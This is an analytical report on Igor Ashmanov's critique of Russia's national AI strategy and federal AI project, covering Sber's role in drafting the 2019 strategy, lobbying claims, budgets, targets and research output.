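# Igor Ashmanov's critique of Russia's national AI strategy and state AI programmes

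## Who is Igor Ashmanov, and what are Russia's state AI programmes?

Igor Ashmanov, born in Moscow in 1962, is a Russian software entrepreneur and a public critic of Russia's state AI policy. He has worked on language technology since the 1980s and sits on the Human Rights Council, which advises the Russian president on civil society and human rights. The state's AI policy consists mainly of the National AI Strategy and the federal AI project. President Vladimir Putin approved the strategy, which runs to 2030, in October 2019 and revised it in February 2024. The federal project is the government spending programme that carries it out. Ashmanov criticises both, along with the influence of Sber, Russia's largest bank, which is state-controlled and one of the country's leading AI developers.

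### From a spell checker to media monitoring

Ashmanov comes from a family of mathematicians and studied abstract algebra at Moscow State University, graduating in 1983. He started work in the AI department of the Dorodnitsyn Computing Centre, where his projects included a system for talking to a computer in ordinary language. In 1987 he joined the team behind ORFO, a Russian spell checker. Most of that team, including its leader, left for the United States around the time of the attempted coup of August 1991. Ashmanov stayed and took over the project. Microsoft chose ORFO for the Russian edition of Office in 1994 and bought it a year later.

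He then co-founded MediaLingua, which made electronic dictionaries. In 1999 he moved to Rambler, a web portal with its own search engine, as head of software research and development. He became chief operating officer in 2001 and left that May. Rambler had changed owners three times during his year and a half there, and by his account none of the new owners took much interest in the search engine. He wrote a book about the experience, *Life Inside a Bubble*, which sold well.

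He next founded Ashmanov & Partners, which became known for search engine optimisation, or getting clients' websites to rank higher in search results. A loose group of companies formed around it. Nanosemantics, founded in 2005, builds chatbots. Kribrum, which Ashmanov & Partners set up in 2010 with the security company InfoWatch, monitors what people write about its clients on social media.

Ashmanov has spent decades building software that handles human language, so he knows the technology first-hand. But he also has a commercial stake in the field he criticises, since Nanosemantics sells AI products in a country where Sber is a far larger developer. He has experience with state funding too, as a fund belonging to the communications ministry invested in Kribrum in 2016.

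Ashmanov is not an opposition figure. He became co-chair of the nationalist Great Fatherland Party in 2012 and has sat on working groups on the digital economy at the presidential administration, the parliament and the communications ministry. He also lectures on information warfare at the military academy of the General Staff.

### The Human Rights Council

The Human Rights Council can do little more than advise and propose. Valery Fadeyev has chaired it since October 2019. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin Adds War Supporters to Russia's Human Rights Council* (2025), it has around 60 members, whose positions have become increasingly pro-Kremlin. Putin dropped five members in a reshuffle in December 2025, but Ashmanov was not among them.

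The Council has spent a fair amount of time on digital matters. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* describes an online round table that the Council held on the risks of digitalisation, with Ashmanov among the participants. Fadeyev raised concerns there including bullying on social networks, censorship by commercial companies, and surveillance, and he proposed a special commission on the subject with a focus on human rights.

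The Council also drafted a "concept", essentially a policy paper, on protecting citizens' rights in the digital space. In March 2021, the state news agency TASS (2021) reported that the Council would release the draft for discussion that spring and that Putin had told the government to consider it by 1 August. The Council hoped the concept would lead to changes in the law, perhaps even a Digital Code. Its stated purposes included digital sovereignty and the country's economic interests as well as citizens' rights. TASS did not name the drafters, so it is unclear how much of the concept is Ashmanov's work.

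He does not always side with officials in these debates. At a forum on online anonymity at HSE University in Moscow, Ashmanov disagreed with Anton Gorelkin, who chairs the board of the internet organisation ROCIT and argued that law-abiding people do not need anonymity.

### The 2019 strategy

Putin signed Decree No. 490, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019) ("On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation"), on 10 October 2019. The decree proper is very short. Besides approving the strategy, it gives the government three orders:

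- by 15 December 2019, amend the existing national programme "Digital Economy" and approve a federal AI project within it;
- report to the president every year on progress;
- provide for the work in every federal budget from 2020 to 2030.

Everything else is in the attached strategy, which runs to 59 numbered paragraphs.

The strategy defines AI broadly, as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including learning and finding answers without a preset algorithm, and whose results on specific tasks are at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. The set includes communications infrastructure and data-processing services as well as software. A data centre can therefore count as AI, so totals for Russia's AI spending may include data centres as well as trained models.

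The strategy also distinguishes weak AI, which handles only narrow tasks, from universal or "strong" AI, which could solve varied problems and adapt to changing conditions as a person does. It classes the machine learning of 2019 as weak AI but directs basic research towards strong AI.

Paragraph 23 lists the aims: a better standard of living, national security and public order, and an economy that stays competitive, "including leading positions in the world" in AI. To meet these aims, the state has six tasks: support research, develop AI software, improve the availability and quality of data, do the same for hardware, train specialists and inform the public, and build a system of regulation. The regulation includes the experimental legal regime, under which companies may test digital technology with some ordinary legal requirements lifted.

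The strategy cites Russia's mathematical education and its programmers' record in international olympiads as grounds for optimism, along with forecasts that the world market for AI solutions would grow from $21.5 billion in 2018 to almost $140 billion by 2024. It also warns that a few leading companies are putting up barriers to everyone else, and that without competitive AI Russia will fall behind economically and technologically. It therefore adopts the principle of "technological sovereignty", under which Russia should mostly use AI made in Russia. This approach is now usually called sovereign AI, meaning systems that a country builds and runs at home so as not to depend on foreign suppliers.

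Two more of the seven binding principles bear directly on Ashmanov's critique. One is "reasonable thrift", which means using existing policy measures first. The other forbids actions that restrict competition between Russian organisations working on AI.

The strategy sets deadlines of 2024 and 2030 but contains hardly any numbers. By 2024 Russia was to have microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as the world's best, and "substantial growth" in AI publications and citations. By 2030 it is to have eliminated its shortage of specialists, and Russian developers of AI software are to be among the leaders of the world market. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which published an English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), describes the goals as qualitative. That seems right, because nobody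 could tell from the strategy alone how many articles would amount to substantial growth, or what any of the goals should cost.

### The federal AI project

In the Russian system, a federal project assigns money, yearly targets and responsible officials to the aims that a strategy sets.

*Искусственный интеллект* ("Artificial Intelligence"), a set of slides by deputy economy minister Tarasenko (2019) from the month of the decree, laid out how the parts were meant to fit together. State money and state measures would go through the federal project, and private money through separate agreements of intent that the government made with Sber, then called Sberbank, and with the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state investment company. A "road map" for the whole field was due by the end of the year. It is a little odd that the government order on the Sberbank agreement dates from 8 July 2019,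 three months before the strategy existed.

The same slides contain a draft of the federal project, which puts figures on what the strategy describes in qualitative terms. The draft has eight blocks of measures, 35 planned results and a total of 111 billion roubles.

| Indicator in the 2019 draft (Tarasenko) | 2018 | Target for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI products and services made and sold, billion roubles a year | 2.1 | 80.1 |
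| AI patent applications a year | 245 | 1,000 |
| Russian AI articles in international databases, a year | 798 | 3,200 |
| AI specialists graduating from higher education, a year | 500 | 2,500 |
| Specialists working in the field | 4,700 | 13,000 |
| Spending on popularising AI, billion roubles, cumulative | 0 | 5 |

"Substantial growth" in publications meant a fourfold rise in six years, and sales were to rise almost fortyfold. The last row is a strange target because it measures government spending rather than its results, so officials could meet it simply by spending the money.

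These figures come from a draft, not the version the government finally adopted. The federal project missed the decree's deadline by more than a year. According to *National strategy*, a government page on the National AI Portal, it was approved in 2021 with 24.1 billion roubles from the budget and 5.1 billion from other sources. That is roughly a quarter of the draft total, so some of the targets may well have been lowered too. The portal lists Dmitry Grigorenko as the project's curator and Grigory Borisenko as its manager.

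The 2019 strategy places the government's commission on digital development above them, in charge of overall coordination. It also provides for an association of organisations that develop and deploy AI, which helps plan and monitor the measures and propose changes to the strategy. Companies therefore had a formal role in the process from the start, apart from any influence they had on the text beforehand.

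### The 2024 update

Under the 2019 decree, the president was to revise the strategy every three years, so a revision was due in late 2022, but it came in February 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* identifies it as Decree No. 124 of 15 February and says it aims to promote the development and use of AI.

The update was partly meant to catch up with the technology. DataGuidance, in *Russia*, lists new definitions for "large generative models", "artificial intelligence model", "strong artificial intelligence" and "dataset". The main addition is large generative models, which the 2019 strategy does not cover. Generative models include large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. The other terms are less new. The 2019 text already defined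 a dataset and described strong AI, though it did not give strong AI a separate entry.

Werner (2024), in *Russia Updates National AI Strategy*, reports that the decree updating the strategy set a deadline of 1 July 2024 for making AI development part of a wider state programme. If the government followed Putin's order, AI spending is now part of a larger package, much as the original federal project was part of "Digital Economy". That makes the spending harder to track from outside, since a reader of the budget has to separate AI from whatever else the package pays for.

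### The four charges

The critique associated with Ashmanov consists of four charges. The first is that Sber and other large companies lobbied successfully to bend state policy towards their own interests. The second is that officials and companies hype AI, promising much more than Russia can deliver. The third is that the state wastes public money on AI, with too little to show for it. The fourth is that the state neglects risk, pushing AI into people's lives without properly guarding against the harm it can do.

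A search found no dated statements by Ashmanov on lobbying or waste.

The closest source to an accusation of hype is Nakanune.RU's *Ашманов*, an interview that the Russian news site had online by July 2026. In the headline, Ashmanov says that Russia will not catch up with the United States in AI and needs "asymmetric actions" instead. This seems to conflict with the strategy's aim of leading positions in the world, but it is a judgement about what Russia can achieve. It becomes an accusation of hype only if the people promising leadership should have known better.

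In an undated remark quoted in Invest in Regions' summary of a business discussion, Ashmanov warned that someone could shut down nearly all the phones in the country in a day, and that "the more dependent we are, the greater the danger." The summary identifies him as general director of Kribrum. He was talking about cyber war and digital technology in general, and did not criticise the state's AI programmes in this remark.

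## Did Sber and other companies shape the strategy in their own interest?

Sber prepared the draft of the 2019 strategy at Putin's request, so the bank's influence was official from the start. The lobbying charge is that Sber also wrote much of the final text and gained from it, while the public lost out. There is good evidence that Sber led the drafting, some evidence that it stood to gain, and very little evidence of harm to the public.

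### What Ashmanov has said about companies

Without a dated statement from Ashmanov on lobbying, it is uncertain which lobbyists he means or what he thinks they wanted. Two dated statements on related subjects give some idea of whom he blames when technology goes wrong.

In May 2024 Ashmanov criticised Yandex, Sber's main Russian rival in AI, over its voice assistants. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024), Fadeyev, the council's head, had complained that the assistants avoided political questions. Ashmanov objected that Yandex was marketing them as companions for children, and said that "a child should have only one answer". Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's director of AI development, replied that avoiding an answer was the best the company could do, because a wrong one would probably lead to a ban. Ashmanov's complaint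 was about a product, not about lobbying. Kraynov's reply also counts against the idea that big companies run Russian AI policy, since Yandex evidently feared the state.

The other statement is the headline of a July 2026 interview with Nakanune.RU, in which Ashmanov says the authorities are wrong to try to solve social problems by technical means. Here he blames officials. Companies that sell such technology have an obvious reason to encourage this mistake, but officials could also make it without their encouragement.

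The case for the lobbying charge therefore rests on the public record and on critics other than Ashmanov.

### From Putin's request to the decree

German Gref, Sber's chief executive, was promoting digital technology as a national project well before the strategy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), he suggested in 2016 that Russia could turn to the digital economy instead of relying on oil and gas.

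In May 2019 Putin ordered Sber to combine the existing proposals for speeding up AI in Russia. *Sneak Preview* (Bendett, 2019), a 10 September article on the American site Defense One, describes the draft from Russian press coverage and reports that it went to Putin for review that summer. He signed the decree a month after the article appeared, about five months after his order to Sber.

Part of Sber's task was to compile. Bendett adds that the draft appears to follow a 2018 AI road map from the defence ministry, the education and science ministry and the Academy of Sciences. So at least some of what looks like Sber's agenda was already the state's agenda.

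The draft and the final strategy cover much the same ground:

| Subject | Sber's draft, as Bendett describes it | The strategy of October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | Faster chips for AI that use less electricity | Chips as fast and energy-efficient as the world's best by 2024 |
| Research | More AI articles by Russian researchers | "Substantial growth" in publications by 2024 |
| Data | Online repositories, and rules on access to data that the government collects | Better availability and quality of data |
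| Training | University courses in data analysis and a free second master's degree | No shortage of specialists by 2030 |
| Regulation | Legal and ethical rules, including on who is liable for damage | A system of regulation, with room for experiments |
| Schools | AI to tailor teaching in at least half of Russian schools | Hardly any numerical targets of this kind |
| Companies | Very little on the private sector's role | An association of AI organisations, and a ban on restricting competition between them |

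The overlap in the first five rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any national AI strategy would cover chips, research, data, training and regulation, whoever wrote it. Shared wording would be much better evidence, but Bendett summarises the draft and quotes only a few phrases.

If Bendett is right that the draft was "largely mute" on the private sector, then the passages that gave companies a formal role were probably added after Sber submitted it. The ban on restricting competition may have been added then too. On paper, that ban works against the largest developer, so either Sber accepted a limit on itself or someone in government imposed one. This is a guess based on a second-hand summary, though, and the press coverage may have left out passages that were already in the draft.

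Other experts objected to the draft. According to Bendett, researchers at the Academy of Sciences said it defined artificial intelligence incorrectly, left "data exchange" unclear and gave imprecise directions for training teachers. The final strategy has a long definition of AI, but it is unclear whether anyone rewrote the definition in response to the criticism.

Sber therefore led the drafting, and its draft broadly resembles the final strategy. It is unknown how much of the final wording came from Sber.

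### Was Sber the right body to ask?

One reply to the lobbying charge is that the state asked for the draft and few other Russian organisations knew enough to write one. Both points have some merit. Lobbyists normally have to seek influence, but Putin gave Sber the job, so if the strategy favours the bank, he and the government are at least as responsible as Gref. Sber also had practical experience, since it was already one of the main advocates of AI in Russian finance.

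Sber's expertise only partly justifies its role in drafting the strategy. Few Russian organisations could match Sber at building commercial AI products, but writing public policy takes different skills. Two ministries and the Academy of Sciences had produced a road map a year earlier, and the Academy's researchers knew the field well enough to find fault with Sber's definitions. The government could have had them write the draft and then invited Sber to comment. Whoever writes the first draft sets the terms for everyone else's comments, which is a good reason not to give the job to a company with a large stake in the outcome.

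The state holds a majority of Sber's shares, so it receives some of any profit the bank makes from favourable policy. Their interests therefore overlap more than they would if Sber were a private company, but they are not the same. A finance minister might be happy with a larger dividend from Sber while a smaller AI company loses its customers.

### What Sber stood to gain

Several of the draft's proposals would have suited a large bank that develops AI. They included tax incentives for private investment, new forms of public-private partnership and rules on access to government data. Others would have lowered the legal barriers to using pupils' personal information in schools and established who owns biomedical data and who may use it.

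But much of the draft has no obvious benefit for Sber. Bendett also lists a new way of measuring a researcher's contribution to science, subsidies for prototype chips, and pay for AI specialists that matches the top ten countries. The pay proposal could have raised Sber's wage bill. The draft would also have given citizens tools to manage their personal data and anonymise what they had made public, which could have left companies with less data to use. It reads like a wish list for the whole field that includes Sber's interests.

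The clearest sign of a direct gain comes from a separate project. Gaaze (2019), in *How the Kremlin Set Its Sights on Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a plan, which the newspaper Kommersant reported on 13 August 2019, for Sber and the city of Moscow to run AI experiments together under a special legal framework. They would use anonymised data on payments, parking tickets, health screenings and fines, along with federal and regional records. The oversight council was to include:

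- Gref himself;
- Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin;
- Sergei Kiriyenko and Andrei Belousov, for the Kremlin;
- Maxim Akimov, the deputy prime minister for the digital economy and the only cabinet member;
- experts in the field.

Gref would thus have helped to oversee his own bank's experiments.

Gaaze, a critic of both the bank and the Kremlin, argues that Sber made the deal to get more out of its customers in a stagnating economy, and that the Kremlin made it to learn more about voters. He imagines a bank that steers a borrower's behaviour until the mortgage is paid off. He offers no document or witness showing that Sber had such a plan, so his account of its motives is informed opinion. The conflict of interest on the council is a fact, at least for the plan as Kommersant reported it.

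Sber and the city were planning this project about two months before Putin signed the decree, so the strategy cannot have made it possible. This timing shows that Sber already had access to senior officials and could pursue valuable deals without the strategy.

Direct subsidy is a less convincing motive, at least on today's figures. Gref said in November 2025 that Sber would invest 350 billion roubles in AI in 2026, up from 150 billion in 2025 and just over 100 billion in 2024, according to Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025). The federal project's total budget funding, 24.1 billion roubles, is about 7% of that 2026 figure. Sber presumably spent far less in 2019, when the draft federal project came to 111 billion roubles, so public money may have looked more attractive then.

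Sber now has more to gain from light regulation and from demand for Russian-made AI, and its executives argue for both. Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's first deputy, argued for light regulation in an interview on 12 December 2024. Brussels Signal's *EU overregulation gives edge to Russian AI, Moscow bank boss says* (2024) reports him saying that the European Union and China were both putting too many obstacles in developers' way. Inside Telecom's *Russia Will Boost AI Clout Despite West's Sanctions* quotes him warning that Russia might start losing the race "as soon as bans appear". He also praised Russia as a place where people "are not punished for experimenting".

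He has compared the influence that leading countries will gain from AI to that of nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners* (2025). He counted Russia among seven countries with home-grown AI. In July 2026 he called for a sovereign AI "stack", meaning all the layers of technology that AI needs, in case Russia lost access to Chinese models, according to the AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026). Sber would be an obvious supplier, but that does not make the argument wrong, since a country that relies on foreign models can lose access to them.

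Russia's central bank, like Sber, wants light regulation. Its head, Elvira Nabiullina, called overregulation the main AI risk at present, according to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026). She wanted the law to set out general concepts and encourage Russian models, and opposed detailed restrictions for now. A policy of light regulation is therefore poor evidence of lobbying by Sber.

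### Companies' influence since 2019

The evidence of corporate influence is better for recent years than for 2019, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. The AI Alliance brings together large Russian technology and industrial companies to promote AI and advise the state. It matches the kind of association the 2019 strategy provided for, although a search found neither its founding date nor a full member list. Vedyakhin chairs its supervisory board.

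In July 2026 the AI Alliance (2026) said it had played a "key role" in drafting Russia's bill on artificial intelligence by presenting a joint position for business. The heads of its member companies sit on the president's AI task force and lead key working groups. Vedyakhin said this had made it possible to build the best business practices into public policy. An industry association has reason to exaggerate its importance, and he was speaking to a Chinese publication during an AI conference. Even so, the claim about seats on the task force is specific, and those seats give companies a say while the rules are still being written.

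The Alliance also runs six industry clubs, for finance, agribusiness, transport, telecommunications, healthcare and construction, which develop common standards for using AI. It is working on a method for measuring the financial effect of AI in any sector of the economy. If the state adopts that method, independent researchers should check it closely, because companies that sell AI would have helped design it.

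Sber also helps plan research. In February 2024 it began a foresight study with HSE University, a structured forecast of AI's development by more than 50 experts. Putin approved the update to the strategy that month, so the study's findings came too late to shape it. They are going into the state's Unified Research and Development Programme for AI instead, and officials and researchers discussed early results at the government's Coordination Centre. This gives Sber a chance to influence which research the state supports, though it shares that influence with HSE and the experts.

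The bank also has unusually good access to the president. On 19 November 2025 Putin received a 90-minute briefing on AI at Sber's headquarters, according to Interfax's *Putin receives detailed information about AI development in Russia, world* (2025). The briefing compared AI development around the world and covered the use of AI in public administration. If Sber's staff prepared it, as the venue suggests, Putin was learning about Russian AI from one of its biggest developers.

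Access to lawmakers does not guarantee their agreement, however. In July 2026, Gref gave a long speech on the promise of AI to the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament. The senators thanked him for the lesson and then spoke at length about the technology's flaws, including a possible tendency to commit war crimes, as Kommersant reported in *Я ему про Anthropic, а он мне про Palantir* (2026) ("I Tell Him About Anthropic, and He Tells Me About Palantir").

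### Did the public lose out?

Gaaze's main complaint was that the Kremlin and Sber were settling important questions without asking the public. These included whether patients could manage their own medical records and get a discount for handing them over, and whether a company could collect data from government portals and would have to share what it learned. He wanted a broad debate before either Sber or the Kremlin started experimenting. He also argued that the United States and China had spread control of AI among several powerful groups, while Russia was concentrating it. Bendett similarly describes the Russian effort as "top-down", with state-run and state-affiliated institutions at the centre.

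These are good reasons to distrust the process, but they do not show that the public ended up with a worse strategy. For that, a critic would need some idea of what a different author would have written. The closest alternative is the 2018 road map from the two ministries and the Academy. Sber's draft appears to follow it, so a strategy written without Sber might have been rather similar.

Harm to competition is more likely. Inside Telecom described the Russian AI market as dominated by Sber and Yandex, although Vedyakhin expected growing investment in startups to break up that dominance. A policy that entrenched the two companies would hurt smaller developers and probably their customers. But Sber's own spending, rather than the strategy, could explain its position, and Yandex became a market leader without being assigned to draft the strategy.

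### Ashmanov's own interest

Ashmanov would have something to gain from a weaker Sber, and his company Nanosemantics builds chatbots that closely resemble the Yandex assistants he criticised in 2024. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre identified him as chief executive of Ashmanov & Partners when he joined the Human Rights Council's round table on digital risks, so he takes part in these debates as a businessman as well as an adviser on rights. His companies cannot be confirmed as outside the AI Alliance without a full list of its members. If they are outside it, he has no share in the influence it claims over the AI bill.

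But not all of his interests give him a reason to criticise the strategy. A preference for Russian-made AI helps Nanosemantics as well as Sber, and someone concerned only with sales would be unlikely to say publicly that Russia cannot catch up with the United States. His stake in the market is still a reason to check his claims about Sber against other sources. His claims about the drafting of the strategy are easy enough to check, because neither Putin's request nor Bendett's account of the draft depends on Ashmanov's word.

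## Has public money for AI been wasted on hype?

There is no good evidence that Russia wasted its AI budget, but most of the figures needed to judge this are missing. The federal AI project was small. It beat its targets for research papers but had hardly any targets for the use of AI. The charge of hype is stronger than the charge of waste, because the state promised world leadership on a budget too small to achieve it.

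### Ashmanov on the AI race

The headline of the second part of Ashmanov's July 2026 interview with Nakanune.RU reports his view that Russia will not catch up with the United States, but it contains no figures and does not mention wasted money. The interview also covered internet blocking, VPNs, deepfakes and digitalisation.

It is unclear what Ashmanov's "asymmetric actions" would mean for the budget. Alexander Boukhanovsky of ITMO University in St Petersburg also wants "asymmetric solutions", by which he means more AI. He told ITMO News that the United States and China have more scientists than Russia, and that Russia could make up for this with models that imitate scientific creativity. Ashmanov may mean something quite different, but his headline is compatible with a large state programme.

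Ashmanov's pessimism about the AI race is fairly common among Russian experts. In undated slides, the economic development ministry names the United States and China as the leaders and places Russia among those that have their own AI and "are trying to catch up", alongside India, the EU, South Korea and Japan. Kirill Chernovol, a researcher quoted in the Gaidar Institute's *The U.S. and China have formed a duopoly*, thinks Russia could become one of the "secondary AI powers". The strategy's aim of world leadership is therefore hard to reconcile even with the ministry's own slides.

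### Is AI itself overhyped?

AI technology has lived up to most of the hype. The best models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Officials who expected in 2019 that AI would matter a great deal were right.

It is less certain whether investors will get their money back. Researchers at HSE University compared worldwide investment in generative AI with the revenue it brings in and concluded that the technology is developing faster than it is paying off (*HSE Study Reveals Imbalance in the Generative AI Market*). On 26 November 2026, Gref said that there is a bubble because adoption lags behind the cost of development, but he ruled out a financial crisis, Moscow 24 reported.

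Alexander Filippov, who heads the AI centre at the Foundation for Advanced Research, a state research fund, criticised the hype in a June 2026 column in the magazine *Expert*. He argued that the frenzy around AI has influenced both investment strategies and state programmes. He still expects the technology to make real progress once it has become boring. His complaint is about inflated expectations, which do not in themselves show that public money was misspent.

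Since AI works, a poor result in Russia needs an explanation other than the failure of the technology. If the technology had failed, every country's programme would look bad.

### How much has the state spent?

Most of the money in the early plans never reached the federal AI project. At the start of 2020 officials proposed giving it about 90 billion roubles from the budget. By August the figure was 22.4 billion, according to ICT.Moscow's *Developers of "Artificial Intelligence" federal project reduced its budget* (2020), which summarises a Kommersant report. Officials described this as a change in "the approach to budgeting", not a cut. The 22.4 billion would be the central part, and ministries would add money from their own digitalisation budgets, according to an article of the same date that Korus Consulting reposted. The article's headline translates as "Artificially Inflated Intelligence",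 so complaints about hype were already circulating in 2020.

The next round of funding is somewhat larger. The draft federal budget for 2027–2029 allocates just over 35 billion roubles to the project, as reported in RIA Novosti's *На проект "Искусственный интеллект" выделят более 35 миллиардов рублей* (2026).

| Date of plan | Stage | Billion roubles |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | First draft | 111 in total |
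| Early 2020 | Proposal | About 90 from the budget, 125 in total |
| August 2020 | Revised proposal | 22.4 from the budget, plus money from ministries |
| 2021 | Approved project | 24.1 from the budget, 5.1 from other sources |
| October 2026 | Draft budget for 2027–2029 | 8.7 in 2027, 12.9 in 2028, 13.6 in 2029 |

These are all plans. A search found no figures for what the project actually spent in any year.

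After the 2020 change, the federal project had only about 6 billion roubles of budget money a year from 2021 to 2024, which limits how much it can have wasted. The change also makes any waste in the ministries' own budgets harder to trace.

Sber's far larger spending is a separate matter because the bank uses its own money, so the federal budget does not pay directly if a Sber model fails.

AI seems to be gaining priority within the budget. Vedomosti's *Власти могут увеличить бюджет федпроекта «Искусственный интеллект» на 60%* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the authorities were considering a 60% increase for the federal AI project and wanted to focus on getting Russian models used across the economy. If the increase applies to the whole draft budget for 2027–2029, the total would be about 56 billion roubles. A month earlier, CNews' *Финансирование «Экономики данных» сократили на 28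 миллиардов* (2026) reported a cut of about 28 billion roubles over 2026–2028 to Data Economy, the wider national project that includes AI.

Another grant scheme carries a more obvious risk of waste. In August 2026 the government approved 24 new "especially significant" digital projects worth 14.4 billion roubles, not all of them in AI. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that it was also considering raising the state's share of the cost from 50% to 80% for projects that use AI. With less of their own money at stake, companies would have much less reason to abandon projects that were not working. The higher grant might lead companies to start some useful projects they would not otherwise risk, but the state would bear most of the loss if those projects failed.

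### Who gets the money, and for what?

The government's commission on digital development adopted the federal project's "passport", its official plan for 2021 to 2024, in August 2020. The money was to go mainly through these channels:

- a state fund for small technology firms, which was to support at least 569 of them by 2024, along with 66 developers or teams working on open software libraries;
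- the Skolkovo Foundation, which was to help customers pay for at least 50 pilot projects;
- at least six research centres, covering subjects that included "strong" AI and ethics (the economic development ministry's slides now count 13 leading centres);
- universities and a training organisation called University 20.35;
- the Academy of Cryptography, for research on securing AI in state information systems.

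Large developers may still have gained indirectly, for instance by selling AI to the customers that Skolkovo helped.

The project's stated goal was for businesses and citizens to use products based mainly on Russian AI, but only one of its six indicators is about use. It covers federal agencies, all of which were to have AI measures in their digital plans by 2022. The others measure the number of conference papers, trained specialists and developers that received support, the size of the "AI community", and how satisfied people interested in AI are with working conditions in Russia. The satisfaction indicator had no numbers because officials had yet to work out a method. Patent applications and annual sales of AI products were in the 2019 draft but are not among the six. The project's passport also provides for a yearly index covering at least 150 companies, but it measures how ready they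 are to adopt AI.

The project's target of supporting 1,199 AI developers by 2024 is also weaker than it looks. The number is exactly the sum of 569 small firms with grants, 580 projects in an accelerator (a short programme that helps startups develop a product) and 50 pilot projects. Nearly half of the "supported companies" are therefore accelerator projects, and a firm that also won a grant would apparently count twice.

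The training target works in a similar way. It rises from 650 specialists in 2019 to 1,916 in 2021, an increase equal to the 1,266 certificates for further training that University 20.35 was to issue that year. The same calculation gives the targets for 2022 and 2023. The plan seems to include more people with full degrees only in 2024, when the target jumps to 4,241. Further training can be worth paying for, but an employer hiring someone to build a large language model will probably want more than a certificate.

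The monitoring was not very independent either. The passport assigns it to an expert centre funded by a subsidy from the project. The centre sets the method for calculating the indicators, applies it, and reports to the economic development ministry, whose deputy minister ran the project.

### What did the project achieve?

The best results are in research. In 2024 Russian authors published 165 articles on AI in top-quartile journals, against a plan of 90, according to the science ministry's *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*. They also had 111 papers at leading AI conferences, compared with the passport's target of 90 and a 2019 baseline of 33.

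The number of papers at these conferences more than tripled in five years, even as many specialists were leaving the country. This is a real achievement, though modest by world standards, since the largest AI conferences each accept thousands of papers a year. The project can claim only part of the credit, because under its passport, its research centres were to write 36 of the conference papers in 2024, and other science programmes were to produce most of the rest.

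The project beat its 2023 target of 60 top-quartile articles, but the margin depends on the database. The ministry reported 77 such articles in Web of Science and 137 in Scopus.

The ministry also reports Russia's h-index in AI, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. It reached 78 in 2024, and the plan was 56. This is weak evidence about the project, because an h-index builds up over many years. The plan assumed a rise of three points a year, so a result 22 points above it suggests that officials set the target too low or calculated it differently.

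### What have the auditors found?

According to the news agency Prime, Putin said in August 2026 that the Accounts Chamber, Russia's state audit office, had audited the national projects and found strong and weak points. Two searches turned up no audit of the AI project itself.

In October, Accounts Chamber chairman Boris Kovalchuk told the Federation Council that the report on the 2025 federal budget was reliable, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *СП признала достоверным отчет об исполнении бюджета за 2025 год* (2026). This finding covers the accuracy of the accounts, not whether ministries spent the money well.

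The closest thing to a finding of waste concerns IT hardware, not AI spending. CNews reported in June 2026 that the Chamber had found that the finance ministry and the Treasury overpaid by almost 2 billion roubles for Russian IT equipment between 2022 and 2024. AI policy also favours Russian suppliers, and buyers with few suppliers to choose from often pay too much.

The charge of waste is therefore unproven. An audit of the AI project, or even a table comparing yearly spending with results, could confirm or refute it.

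### Is Russia competitive in AI?

The economist Aleksei Kiselev gives the harshest verdict on models. His *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) describes Sber's GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. He blames weak property rights, the lack of independent courts and political competition, sanctions, and the emigration of specialists. He recalls the historian Loren Graham telling a Sber panel in 2016, "You want the milk without the cow," and saying that Russia was good at inventing technology but bad at selling it.

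If Kiselev is right, the state could spend its AI money honestly and still get little for it. Some of his evidence supports this. For example, research spending has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010. But China is an exception to his general rule that countries where a small circle holds all the power stagnate technologically. Kiselev himself says the Chinese developer DeepSeek is helping to transform the world economy. Institutions may well be part of the explanation for Russia, but they cannot be all of it.

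Lack of money is a simpler explanation for Russia's position in the AI race. Chernovol says competing in generative AI takes massive investment in computing power. At November 2026 exchange rates, the federal project's 8.7 billion roubles for 2027 comes to roughly $100 million, and Sber's 350 billion for 2026 to about $4 billion. The largest American technology companies each spend tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres. Even a perfectly run federal project could not have closed that gap, so Russia's position is poor evidence that officials wasted the money and much better evidence that they promised too much.

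These numbers also support Sber's case. Its investment does not look excessive by world standards, and it has produced a home-grown model, which most countries lack. The bank's best argument is that GigaChat would be useful if Russia lost access to the American models, even if it does not beat them. A product used mainly by the state and within Russia is roughly what one would expect from a policy of sovereign AI. It is a partial success if the aim was independence, but a failure if the aim was world leadership.

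Adoption would be the fairest test of the federal project, since its stated goal was wider use of AI. But adoption also has the least evidence available, because the project's indicators mostly measured other things.

### Can AI add 11.2 trillion roubles to GDP?

The official goal is for AI to add 11.2 trillion roubles to Russia's GDP by 2030. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that GDP was 214.3 trillion roubles in 2025, so the goal is equal to about 5% of 2025 GDP.

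How ambitious that is depends on what the figure means. It could mean that GDP in 2030 should be 11.2 trillion roubles higher than it would have been without AI. If the economy kept growing at its 2025 rate of 1%, GDP in 2030 would be about 10.9 trillion roubles above the 2025 level, in 2025 prices, so AI would have to account for all of the growth and a little more. If the 11.2 trillion is instead a total over five years, it averages about 2.2 trillion a year, or 1% of GDP, which is far easier to believe. Inflation would make either version easier to reach if officials count in current roubles.

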